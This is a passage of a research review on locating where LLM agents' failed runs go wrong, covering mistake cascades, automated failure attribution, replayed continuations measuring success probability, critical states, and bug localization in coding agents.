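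The paper describes the 588 runs in the bottom right of the table as failures that built up gradually over several weak decisions. The labels can't show this, because the annotators marked no step in these runs as wrong. Some of the runs may contain a mistake that both annotators missed. Others may have hit a time limit, or a faulty test like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. These runs also inflate another figure, the 84% of failed software and terminal runs that end on a step that looks correct. About half of those runs have no labelled mistake.

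*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the first mistake usually decides a run. Three students marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than each run's decisive one, and another 7% did no harm. This doesn't contradict the low recovery rate found by Rahman and colleagues, who counted only more serious mistakes and defined recovery as solving the whole task.

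Rahman and colleagues are confident in their classification of mistakes and in their finding that leading models have difficulty locating them. They call their results on recovery, on whether agents notice their mistakes, and on differences between domains "directional" because the samples were smaller.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

In software work, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that an error makes the next one 11 to 14 times as likely.

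A mix of error-prone and reliable runs could produce the same pattern even if no error caused another. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of error at every step in a tenth of its runs and a 1% chance in the rest. The chance of a wrong step is then 3.6% after a correct step and 43% after a wrong one. These rates are close to the figures for software, even though the steps within each run are independent. The real runs are unlikely to divide so neatly, and the experiments that planted errors in a model's history did find a causal effect. But we can't infer the size of that effect from how often wrong steps follow each other.

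Rahman and colleagues also conclude that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch an early mistake, rather than because agents make more mistakes on them. But they didn't compare short and long versions of the same work, and their counts are compatible with the small-slips view. The counts from the terminal runs imply that an agent that hasn't yet made a mistake has very roughly a 2% chance of making one at each step. If that chance stayed constant, an agent would get through 30 steps without a mistake 55% of the time, but through 100 steps only 13%. Poor recovery then turns more of those mistakes into failures.

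### Root mistakes and cascades

A root mistake is a new error, while a cascade mistake is a consequence of an earlier one. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that a database is running and then issue six commands that fail. The assumption is the root mistake, and the six commands are cascade mistakes. Someone who only counted mistakes by type would conclude that the agent mostly has trouble with commands.

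Rahman and colleagues had a language model classify the 6,967 mistakes in the software and terminal runs this way. Its agreement with a second model, also from Google's Gemini family, was 0.64 on the scale used for the annotators. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

| Type of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share of this type that are root | Share of all root mistakes |
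|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning, such as an unworkable strategy | 24% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 11% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment, such as a missing library | 7% | 75% | 11% |

Action mistakes are the most common type overall but make up only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning mistakes together account for 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A persistent false belief can lead to many bad commands, so counting every mistake gives too much weight to those commands and too little to the belief that caused them.

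Most action mistakes are cascades from earlier ones, but they are so numerous that they are still the largest single type of root mistake. Rahman and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that failures start with reasoning and planning and that faulty actions are mostly symptoms. The share of mistakes that are root mistakes falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, as one would expect if early errors have more time to produce consequences.

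### Software work and terminal work

Agents recovered from their first mistake in about three quarters of software runs, so the first mistake in software work is usually not decisive. In terminal runs, they recovered in fewer than one in five.

Whether the agent noticed the mistake doesn't seem to explain the difference. In 76% of the software runs with a mistake, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged it, while agents in the terminal usually acknowledged theirs. But within each domain, recovery rates for agents that noticed their first mistake and agents that didn't were within two percentage points of each other.

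Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent can run tests. A failing test reveals an error that the agent's reasoning missed, and a later passing test confirms the repair. A terminal task often provides no such check, so an agent may detect that something is wrong without working out how to fix it.

This explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied the feedback while keeping the task the same. Terminals print error messages too, and the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways. Terminal runs with a mistake averaged 7.5 wrong steps, compared with 2.8 in software, so the mistakes may have been harder to undo. Hiding the test output from a coding agent in some of its runs would test the explanation better.

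### Do runs go wrong early?

Studies disagree about when failures begin. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by hand and found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. In TRAVERSE, the median first mistake comes around step 7 in terminal runs, which have a median length of 24 steps, and around step 14 in software runs of similar length. Qi and colleagues likewise found that decisive errors often fell in the middle or later part of runs in software and customer service, where agents gather information before they commit to anything.

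First mistakes can come early even when every step is equally hard. If each step of a 100-step task has a 5% chance of error, about half of all first mistakes will occur within the first 14 steps, because fewer runs are still free of mistakes at each later step. These studies report where mistakes fall across different tasks. They don't report whether many runs of one task go wrong at the same step, so their results can't show whether a task has a hard early step or the same risk at every step.

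### Why models pick the wrong step

Reading traces takes people so long that researchers have tried to automate it. In the first tests on Who&When, in 2025, the best of three ways of prompting GPT-4o found the labelled step in 14.2% of runs, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 also did poorly.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 found the labelled step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The percentages imply that the test set had only 28 long runs, so small differences between models on those runs mean little.

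A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, may hold more information than its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small Qwen model. The classifier found the labelled step in 48% of the short runs, while prompting the same model found it in at most 14%. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled runs, and it may also have learned where in a run the labels tend to fall.

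Readers often choose a step that comes too late. In one Who&When run, the agent went wrong at step 12, when it clicked a link to an irrelevant page. It then spent many steps trying to recover, and these failed attempts look worse than the click that made them necessary. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". Its method scores each step for signs of error, then raises the scores of earlier steps that the suspicious ones depended on.

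*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces dependencies more explicitly. A language model first maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps and follows each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. Finally, it compares the candidates and chooses the one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a table, step 16 used it to compare the rankings, and step 19 gave the answer as five, when the correct answer was six. The error began at step 16, which left out *Demon Slayer*. A reader might instead suspect step 19, where the wrong number first appears as a final answer, or step 12, which could have retrieved an incomplete table. Following the links back from step 19 shows that the table did contain the film and that step 19 only repeated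 the error from step 16.

DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs, the best result of the eight methods Deng and colleagues compared. When they kept the same candidate steps and evidence but removed the links between them, accuracy fell to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the links help. But in runs of 33 steps or more, even the full method found the labelled step only 17.2% of the time.

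Qi and colleagues' method, TrajDebug, focuses on what happens to an error after it occurs. It flags a step only if it can quote both the wrong statement or action and the instruction or observation that it contradicts. It then checks whether the agent later repaired the error and whether the error left a lasting effect, such as an order that can't be cancelled or a large loss of time. It discards errors that did no lasting harm, then looks for the decisive one among the rest. Without this classification of errors, its accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks, fell from 24.4% to 16.3%.

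The table collects the best results in these papers. They come from different models, methods and labels, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

| Runs | Best exact accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 52% | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly by Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long | 39% | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly by Zheng and colleagues |
| TRAVERSE, software | 27% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested by Rahman and colleagues |
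| TRAVERSE, terminal | 32% | GPT-5.5, tested by Rahman and colleagues |
| TRAVERSE, science | 63% | GPT-5.5, tested by Rahman and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | TrajDebug, by Qi and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, text | 80% | DeFA, by Deng and colleagues |

Models often come close without finding the exact step. GPT-5.5 chose the right step in 22% of the TRAVERSE software runs but came within three steps of it in 49%. Getting that close may be enough for a programmer debugging an agent, but not for a researcher who wants to know which decision was hard.

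Accuracy is highest on Who&When Pro, where the researchers planted the errors. DeFA accounts for only part of this result. Simply asking the same underlying model for the decisive step gave the right answer in 70% of the Pro runs and 18% of the original Who&When runs. A single planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and its location is certain. Some of the low scores on natural failures may therefore reflect doubtful labels as well as poor reading of the traces.

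### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own reader, Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs. They first trained it on written analyses that matched the human labels, and then on its own analyses, which they rewarded according to the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught.

For a run that contained mistakes, the reward for labelling its steps was the product of these two shares. A model that called every step correct would therefore score zero, whereas averaging the shares would have given it 0.5.

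Rahman and colleagues report that, on runs held back from training, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger general models did. They then had an agent attempt a task several times, used Scout to rate each complete run, and took the highest-rated one as the agent's answer.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
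| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

Scout's gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to seven or eight more solved tasks out of 89. Scout had trained on runs from Terminal-Bench and the SWE-bench family, so familiarity with the tasks may have helped. On BixBench, which it had not trained on, choosing with Scout raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Scout achieved these gains by ranking the attempts by the probability it gave that each whole run was correct, which doesn't directly require finding the first mistake. Training on individual steps may have made those probabilities more accurate, but the experiment doesn't separate skill at judging whole runs from skill at finding the first mistake.

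Qi and colleagues came closer to testing whether locating a mistake helps an agent succeed. They gave an agent a diagnosis of each failed run and let it try the task again. Across two customer-service domains and a sample of SWE-bench Verified, average success rose from 78% to 89% with TrajDebug's diagnosis, and to 87% when the same underlying model diagnosed the run from a simple prompt. They didn't report a success rate for second attempts without a diagnosis, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

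## What replaying runs from the middle shows about where success is lost

Marking the mistake in a trace involves guessing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An experimenter can test this guess by restoring the agent's computer to its state at that point and letting the agent continue from there many times. Shen and colleagues did this for 107 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, using the same two agents whose repeated runs showed how much tasks differ.

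### The chance of success partway through a run

The prefix value at step t is the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from that point with its remaining budget of steps:

V(t) = P(success | the run up to and including step t)

The drop at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t), which is negative if the step improved the agent's chances. V(0) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and V is zero at the end of a failed run. When the drops over a failed run are added together, the values in between cancel and the total is V(0).

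V(t − 1) averages over everything the agent might do next, so a drop compares the step the agent took with its own typical next step, not with a perfect one. Suppose a task succeeds if and only if one particular step goes right. Failing at that step lowers V by 0.9 if the agent gets it right nine times in ten, but by only 0.1 if the agent gets it right once in ten, because its chances were already poor. A large drop therefore indicates a mistake that is unusual for the agent, and a step it can never do produces no drop.

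To rebuild a run, Shen and colleagues started a fresh container and executed the recorded commands in order. After each command, they checked that the output and the changed files matched the original. They discarded any run that didn't match, usually because a command had printed something unpredictable, such as a random token. About three quarters of the runs passed. The agent then received the original messages up to the chosen step and continued with a new random seed and the rest of its 100 steps. A continuation counted as a success if it passed SWE-bench's tests.

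They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell sharply between two neighbouring points, they tested points in between to locate the drop more precisely. They then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. Each curve took 331 continuations on average.

The point of no return is the earliest step after which V stays near zero. Shen and colleagues required 95% confidence that V was at most 0.15, which in practice meant 24 continuations with no successes. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied a similar method to a model that controls a robot, but with only four continuations from each point. A robot that still had a 30% chance of success would fail all four 24% of the time, so the paper also required every later point to look hopeless.

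Human readers have tried to find the same point without replaying runs. Zhao and colleagues judged that half of 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs were past recovery by about step 12, and that visible signs of failure typically appeared around step 16. But they called a run unrecoverable if the agent didn't recover in that run, and every failed run meets that definition from some point on. Replaying shows whether the agent could have recovered on another attempt.

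### Cliffs and erosion

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if at least half of the total loss happens at one step, and erosion otherwise. The table shows two invented six-step runs.

| After step | Value, run A | Drop, run A | Value, run B | Drop, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
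| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

Step 3 is the decisive step in both runs. It accounts for 58% of the loss in run A (0.35 of 0.60), which counts as a cliff, but only 33% in run B, which counts as erosion. With a threshold of 0.15, both runs pass the point of no return at step 5.

The product rule predicts only cliffs, whether runs fail at hard steps or through small slips. In the uniform 100-step task, V starts at 0.50, rises slightly with each correct step, and falls to zero at the first error. The concentrated task behaves the same way, except that V rises only when the agent gets past a hard step. Erosion happens when an agent makes an error that lowers V without reducing it to zero, which the product rule doesn't allow. Counting cliffs and erosions therefore tests whether runs usually fail at a single fatal step, but not whether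 that step was hard.

### What the curves showed

The first agent's 47 failed runs consisted of 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, and the second agent's 60 consisted of 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. Nearly two thirds of the failures therefore don't fit the assumption behind both LeCun's formula and Ord's chain of subtasks that a run fails because of a single fatal error.

Few of the erosions were steady declines, though. In 26 of the first agent's 47 runs, V stayed within 10% of its starting level until the largest drop. Only 17 runs were cliffs, so at least nine of those 26 were erosions that began with their largest drop and continued to decline afterwards. In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the total loss, whereas an even decline over the median length of 75 steps would lose 1.3% at each step. Some of this unevenness comes from the measurement, since an estimate based on eight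 continuations can only change in multiples of one eighth, and even a smooth decline would appear as a series of sudden drops.

One cliff involved a bug in how Matplotlib, a Python charting library, spaces subfigures. After step 5, the agent had read the relevant class, and 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the fault must lie in a different class and searched for that one, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. In an erosion on SymPy, an algebra library, the agent became convinced that a particular function was producing invalid numbers. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, but the chance of success dwindled over roughly the next twenty steps as the agent pursued this idea.

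The largest drop came 28% of the way through the median run for the first agent and 27% for the second. In 35 of the first agent's 47 runs, it came no later than the first edit to the code. Reading steps were 81% of the decisive steps but also 75% of all steps, so reading was hardly more dangerous than anything else. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, which is more informative.

A step that only reads a file can be decisive because of what the agent does next. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step with almost no direct effect can have a large total effect by changing what the agent chooses later. The search at step 6 committed the agent to the wrong explanation without damaging the Matplotlib code.

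This may be why judges who read traces so often choose other steps. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of the first agent's runs, then measured V before and after the marked steps. The success rate didn't fall at all at 64 of the 95 steps they tested, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. For the second agent, 63% of the labels they tested showed no fall. Hindsight probably contributes. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that model judges change which step they blame when they can see the later steps.

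Some of the marked steps may still have mattered a little, because Shen and colleagues typically ran 16 continuations on each side. With that many, a step that cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4 would show no drop in about a third of tests.

### Starting again

If a run is going badly, the agent may do better to start over. Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the earliest step at which a fresh run, limited to the remaining steps, had a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They then calculated the success rate on the first agent's affected tasks under different rules.

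| When to restart | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| At the restart point | 0.57 |
| At the decisive step | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 |
| At the step a model judge marked | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 |

Restarting when a judge marked a mistake lowered the success rate, because the mark often came too late for a fresh run to finish. Some judges also marked mistakes in most of the successful runs, and restarting those discards successes. The three best rules assume that nobody restarts a run that was going to succeed, and they rely on curves that took hundreds of continuations to measure. They show how useful this information would be to a developer who could get it without so much computation. For the second agent, which rarely finished a task quickly, restarting at the restart point added only 0.05.

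Shen and colleagues also actually ran the restarts. Thirty of the first agent's runs had a restart point, and eight new attempts from each point succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing without a restart.

Thirteen of those 30 restart points were at step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same, so any predicted gain there was noise. As expected, fresh attempts in these runs succeeded about as often (26%) as continuing did (27%). In the other 17 runs, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time and continuing succeeded 25% of the time. The whole gain came from these 17 runs, but it may be somewhat exaggerated because Shen and colleagues picked the points where continuing had looked bad.

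In the clearest case, a problem from the machine learning library scikit-learn, the agent's chance of success had fallen to about zero by step 19. When the agent started over with the remaining 81 steps, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts. The task was therefore well within its ability, and it usually avoided whatever mistake it made in the failed run. As this report defines the terms, the step where it made that mistake was decisive but not hard.

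Shen and colleagues included up to three failed runs per task, but they don't report whether those runs adopted the same wrong idea. A shared wrong idea would have pointed to a hard step.

Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGraph*, come closer to testing this. They grouped similar steps from runs by five models on the same task, and called a group a trap if the runs that passed through it tended to fail. They then watched new runs on SWE-bench Verified for states that resembled a trap. Agents that carried on from such a state without intervention still solved 40.4% of the problems. They also tried two small interventions, a note suggesting a diagnosis and more random sampling, and the better one raised this to 43.5%. Different runs do seem to pass through the same bad states, but they often succeed anyway. Some of these states may not be bad, since human annotators judged 36% of a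 sample of traps to be ordinary exploration.

### What could tilt the count

Shen and colleagues probably missed some cliffs because of how they chose tasks. They drew curves only for tasks that an agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of the 150 tasks for the first agent. They excluded the 28 tasks it never solved, because it had no measurable chance of success to lose. If those tasks contain a step that the agent can't do, the study is missing the strongest examples of hard steps. They also excluded the 93 tasks that it solved at least seven times. In a rare failure on one of these, they expect V to stay near one until late in the run, so the loss would fall within a few steps.

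The step budget seems to bias the results towards erosion. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so V can fall even if the agent does nothing wrong. For the first agent, 5 of the 18 runs that used all 100 steps were cliffs, compared with 12 of the 29 that ended with a submitted fix. Erosion is still more common in the second group, but not by much. When Shen and colleagues repeated the first round of measurements on ten runs with the full budget restored, eight kept their shape, one changed from cliff to erosion and one the other way. The budget is a more serious problem for the second agent, whose continuations ran out of steps 58% of the time.

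Random error can push the count in either direction. In a test on artificial curves, the method detected 79% of ordinary cliffs and misclassified 1% of erosions as cliffs. If the real curves behaved like these, the true number of cliffs would be about 21 of 47 for the first agent and 25 of 60 for the second. But a run that starts with little chance of success can be counted as a cliff after losing very little. Four of the first agent's 17 cliffs began with V at 0.12 or below, and one of them went from 0.05 to zero.

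The method is much less reliable at identifying the exact step. Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of the experiment by drawing new random outcomes from the measured curves. The full procedure found the same decisive step in only 28% of repeats and came within three steps of it in 47%. The exact match rate was 39% for cliffs and 22% for erosions, which is expected because erosions have several drops of similar size. An error of a few steps hardly affects the finding that the largest drop comes early, but it matters more for the finding about reading steps, because the step next to a read may be an edit or a test.

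He and colleagues had the same difficulty on a narrower task, in which an agent only had to name the files to change. They ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in runs on 38 problems. The effects of single steps were too small to locate with a practical number of continuations, and most of the variation came from differences between problems. Their result fits a gradual loss of value, but eight continuations would also miss many real drops. If V fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the drop itself.

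### Changing one action at a time

Another way to find the steps that matter is to return to one point, let the agent choose its next action several times, and see how much the outcome varies. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARL* with an agent that answers questions by searching the web. They define the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final score when only the action at that state is random. After that action, the agent uses greedy decoding, which means it always takes the most probable continuation.

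If the score is simply 0 or 1, and a fraction p of the sampled actions leads to success, the criticality is

C = √(p(1 − p))

This is zero if every action leads to the same result and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them succeed. A value above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the actions succeed.

*CARL* measured the criticality of 294 states from 70 questions, meaning how much the agent's choice of action in each state affected the outcome. In more than half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect. In about 10%, criticality was above 0.4. States in which the agent was about to choose a search term or open a web page were more critical than states in which it was about to summarise its findings or give its answer. Early states also tended to be more critical than later ones.

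The apparent conflict with the replay study, where most decisive steps were reads, comes from different meanings of "read". In the coding runs, a read usually means choosing a file or search term and looking at the result, while in *CARL* it means extracting information from a page the agent has already opened. In both studies, much depended on where the agent looked.

Small, equal slips can't produce these results. At a step with a 0.9931 chance of success, criticality would be at most 0.08, so the uniform task would contain no highly critical states. A hard step from the concentrated task, with a 0.707 chance of success, would have a criticality of 0.46. The 10% of states above 0.4 therefore look like hard steps in the sense used here, with the agent's own choices failing at least a fifth of the time.

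Greedy decoding may exaggerate the contrast. Suppose one action gives the agent a 55% chance of eventual success and another gives it 45%. If the most probable continuation succeeds after the first action and fails after the second, the measured difference is 100 percentage points instead of 10. If it has the same result after both, the measured difference is zero.

The questions were also short, at about four states each. Ten percent of the 294 states is 29, so at least 41 of the 70 questions had no highly critical state. On those questions, no single choice in the measured run made much difference to whether the agent succeeded, which roughly fits the mix-of-tasks view.

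### Uncertainty as a sign of a critical state

Measuring criticality directly takes many continuations, so *CARL* tests a proxy that needs less computation. It samples several possible actions at each state and calculates the agent's average uncertainty per token, called action entropy. This was higher at critical states. The size of the difference implies that a randomly chosen critical state would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

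They used this signal to train search agents, starting new attempts from the high-entropy states and learning only from the actions taken after that point. In one comparison, this raised a standard accuracy score from 57.0 to 58.4 while using 60% fewer actions for training. When they chose the branching points at random, the score was 56.2. Entropy must therefore be of some help in identifying which choices are worth exploring, although the improvement is small.

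*CARL* acknowledges that the signal fails when a model is confidently wrong. In one example, the question is who is married to the singer Rosanne Cash. An agent found a page stating that she married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and gave his name without checking whether they were still married. A second agent searched once more and found that she had married John Leventhal in 1995. If the first agent would nearly always have stopped there, the state would have low entropy and low criticality, even though the agent was failing at it. Both measures miss the steps that an agent almost never gets right, as do drops in prefix value.

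### Why a few critical states can produce erosion

A failure can be erosion rather than a cliff even if only a tenth of states matter much, because a tenth of a long run is still several steps. For example, an agent might start a 60-step run with a 0.60 chance of success, where six steps are critical and the other 54 make no difference. If its chance falls by 0.15 at two of the critical steps, 0.10 at another two and 0.05 at the last two, it reaches zero without any step accounting for more than a quarter of the loss.

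The two studies also measure different things. Criticality depends on all the actions an agent might take at a state, whereas a drop depends on the one it took. An agent that chooses well at a critical state gains value there, so a run can pass through many critical states and lose value at only some of them. After a bad choice, a coding agent can often still notice its mistake, so the run loses some value at first rather than all of it in one large drop, then loses more each time the agent misses a chance to recover.

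Erosion could therefore come from several hard steps, if the agent can survive getting one wrong, or from a long series of small missteps. The curves can't easily separate the two, because the method is least accurate at distinguishing many small drops from a few medium ones.

### Decision density

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, give a name to the quantity at issue. They call a state routine if every action the agent might take there leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and critical otherwise. Decision density is the expected number of critical states in a run divided by the number of steps:

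ρ = (expected critical states) / (steps)

In their example, a coding agent that has decided to look at the failing tests can run all of them, run one of them or open a saved log. This choice barely changes its chances of success, but deciding which part of the program contains the bug changes them a great deal.

Pernot and Retault use decision density to explain why agents are slow to learn from long tasks. Many training methods give every step in a run equal credit for the final result, but at routine steps this credit is only noise. Adding routine steps to a task without adding critical ones increases the variance of the noise while the useful signal stays the same. A method that judges each step separately, with perfect estimates, therefore has a signal-to-noise advantage proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the decision density. Cutting the density to a quarter doubles the advantage. In a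 toy environment with adjustable density, this rule accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the measured advantage.

Hard steps flatten the success curve only if they make up a smaller share of longer tasks, in which case decision density would fall as task length increases.

Pernot and Retault admit that exactly routine states are rare in practice, so any measurement of density needs a cut-off for which states count. Without one, even the uniform task would have a density of 1, because a slip at any step changes the outcome. The *CARL* figures suggest a density of 10% for search agents if only states with criticality above 0.4 count, and somewhat under 50% if every state with a noticeable effect counts. But these figures come from runs of about four steps. Finding out whether density falls as tasks get longer would require measuring criticality on short and long tasks of the same kind, which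 neither study did.

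## Is finding the bug the hard step for coding agents?

Nearly every bug fix requires finding the fault, so if one hard step recurs across coding tasks, this is a natural candidate. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common "localization first" approach, in which developers of repair tools expect repair to improve substantially once a system finds the right code.

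Fixing a bug has four stages: finding the file, finding the function or lines to change, writing the change, and verifying that it works. A stage may take an agent one step or dozens. In the shipping fee repair, the agent found the file and the function in steps 2 and 3, wrote the change in step 4, and verified it in step 5.

### How researchers score each stage

Hidden tests check the finished change, but they don't show whether the agent looked in the right place. To find out, researchers compare the agent's change with the accepted fix, the one the project's programmers adopted. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison at three levels. An agent gets credit at the file level if it changed every file that the accepted fix changed, and at the function level if it changed every function that the fix changed. At the line level, it gets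 full credit for changing every block of lines in the accepted fix and half credit for coming within five lines. Extra changes don't count against it.

A valid fix may be in a different place from the accepted one, though. In one SymPy problem, polynomial division gave a wrong answer. The accepted fix corrected a utility function that converts fractions to polynomials. SWE-agent instead added a check to the division code, and its fix passed the tests.

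Majgaonkar and colleagues compared three agents on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Between 92% and 97% of the successful repairs changed all the right files, but only 21% to 34% changed all the right functions, and no more than 8% changed exactly the right blocks of lines. Since most successful repairs don't match at the function and line levels, a mismatch there is weak evidence that an agent was in the wrong place, while a mismatch at the file level is much stronger evidence.

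The accepted fix contains nothing to compare with the agent's verification, so someone has to judge that stage by reading the trace.

### Telling a system where the bug is

Zhao and colleagues tested the localization-first idea with an oracle experiment on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. They gave three repair systems the files and line ranges that each accepted fix changed, but not the new code. Agentless works through a fixed series of stages, KGCompass ranks functions using a map of how parts of the project relate, and ExpeRepair draws on a memory of earlier repairs. All three used DeepSeek-V3, which is now an old model.

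| System | Solved without the location | Solved with it | Newly solved | No longer solved | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 84 | 121 | 46 | 9 | 17% |
| KGCompass | 88 | 129 | 54 | 13 | 19% |
| ExpeRepair | 98 | 117 | 43 | 24 | 9% |

All three systems improved, but none solved half the problems. On these figures, poor localization explains between a tenth and a fifth of the failures. Counting only the newly solved problems would raise that share to between 21% and 25%.

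The lower estimate is probably fairer because of the 46 cases that got worse. In 42 of them, the system had already found at least part of the right location without the hint, so the hint added little new information. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these problems may have changed from solved to unsolved by chance. Chance would also have turned some failures into successes, and the two effects roughly cancel out in the net figure. The hint also changed the text the model read, which may itself have done some harm.

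Suppose a system succeeds only if it finds the bug's location and then does everything else right. By the product rule, its success rate is the chance of finding the location times the chance of doing the rest right once it has. Agentless solved 40% of the problems when it was given the location, so its chance of doing the rest right was about 0.40. It solved 28% without help, which implies a chance of about 0.69 of finding the location. For KGCompass, the chances were about 0.68 of finding the location and 0.43 of doing the rest right. For ExpeRepair, they were about 0.84 and 0.39, so all three systems were more likely to find the bug than to do the rest right.

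The size of the gain also depends on the model and on how the system presents the location. With GPT-4.1 in place of DeepSeek-V3, the hint removed 15% of Agentless's failures and 29% of KGCompass's. When Zhao and colleagues put all three systems' findings into one format for the final repair request, the hint raised KGCompass from 17% to 50% but Agentless only from 36% to 37%. Agentless reached 51% once they also standardized how the hint was written, so the 50% mark is not a firm ceiling.

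More attempts helped only a little. Given the bug's location and ten attempts at each problem, the systems produced at least one correct fix for 49% to 56% of the problems. Each set of ten attempts contained, on average, fewer than two substantially different approaches. Together, the three systems left 101 problems unsolved. Zhao and colleagues' rough labels for these failures mostly describe faulty repairs, such as misusing another part of the program or fixing only some of the cases.

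In another experiment, they added KGCompass's information about related code to Agentless's requests, which already contained the exact location of the bug. The share of problems that Agentless solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 51% to 61%. Meaningless filler of the same length had no effect. This suggests that even when the systems knew which lines to change, they lacked information about the surrounding code that they needed to change them correctly.

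### Most failed agents had found the right file

The three repair systems have less freedom than an agent that chooses every action and can go back and look elsewhere. Majgaonkar and colleagues studied freer agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus) with models from 2024 and 2025. The table pools their counts.

| Benchmark | Success if all the right files were changed | Success otherwise | Failed runs that had changed all the right files |
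|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48% | 13% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68% | 20% | 63% |

Agents that missed a file usually failed, but most failures had another cause. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of finding the right files, because bugs that are harder to find may also be harder to fix.

Majgaonkar and colleagues still call file localization a bottleneck on Verified, where 37% of failed runs missed at least one file. Perfect file-finding could prevent at most that share of failures, since many of those runs would still have written a faulty change. Some may also have read the right file and decided to edit a different one, which is a mistake in diagnosis rather than search.

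In one Django problem, values from a fixed list of choices came back as the wrong type. OpenHands and SWE-agent both reproduced the bug. SWE-agent then tried to change how Django stores the choices when it creates the class, and OpenHands began altering database queries and field validation. Prometheus solved the problem by overriding one short method to change the choices' text representation. All three agents identified what was going wrong, but only Prometheus worked out which part of the program should behave differently.

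A wrong diagnosis of this kind can ruin a run before the agent edits anything, even if it has the right file open. This may be why the largest loss in replayed runs often came before the first edit.

### The hard stage moves with the model and its tools

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four models on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They gave GPT-5.5 each failed run, along with the files from the accepted fix, and had it name the earliest stage that went wrong. Human annotators checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with at least 88% of them.

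For the smallest model, Nemotron-3 with 30 billion parameters, 56% of failures began with finding the file. For the 550-billion-parameter version, only 16% did, and 65% began with writing the change. These shares make the early stages look harder than they are, because a run that fails to find the file never reaches the stage of writing the change. Each stage's success rate corrects for this by counting only the runs that reached the stage and measuring the share that did not fail there.

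| Model and tools | Find the file | Find the lines | Write the change | Verify it | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
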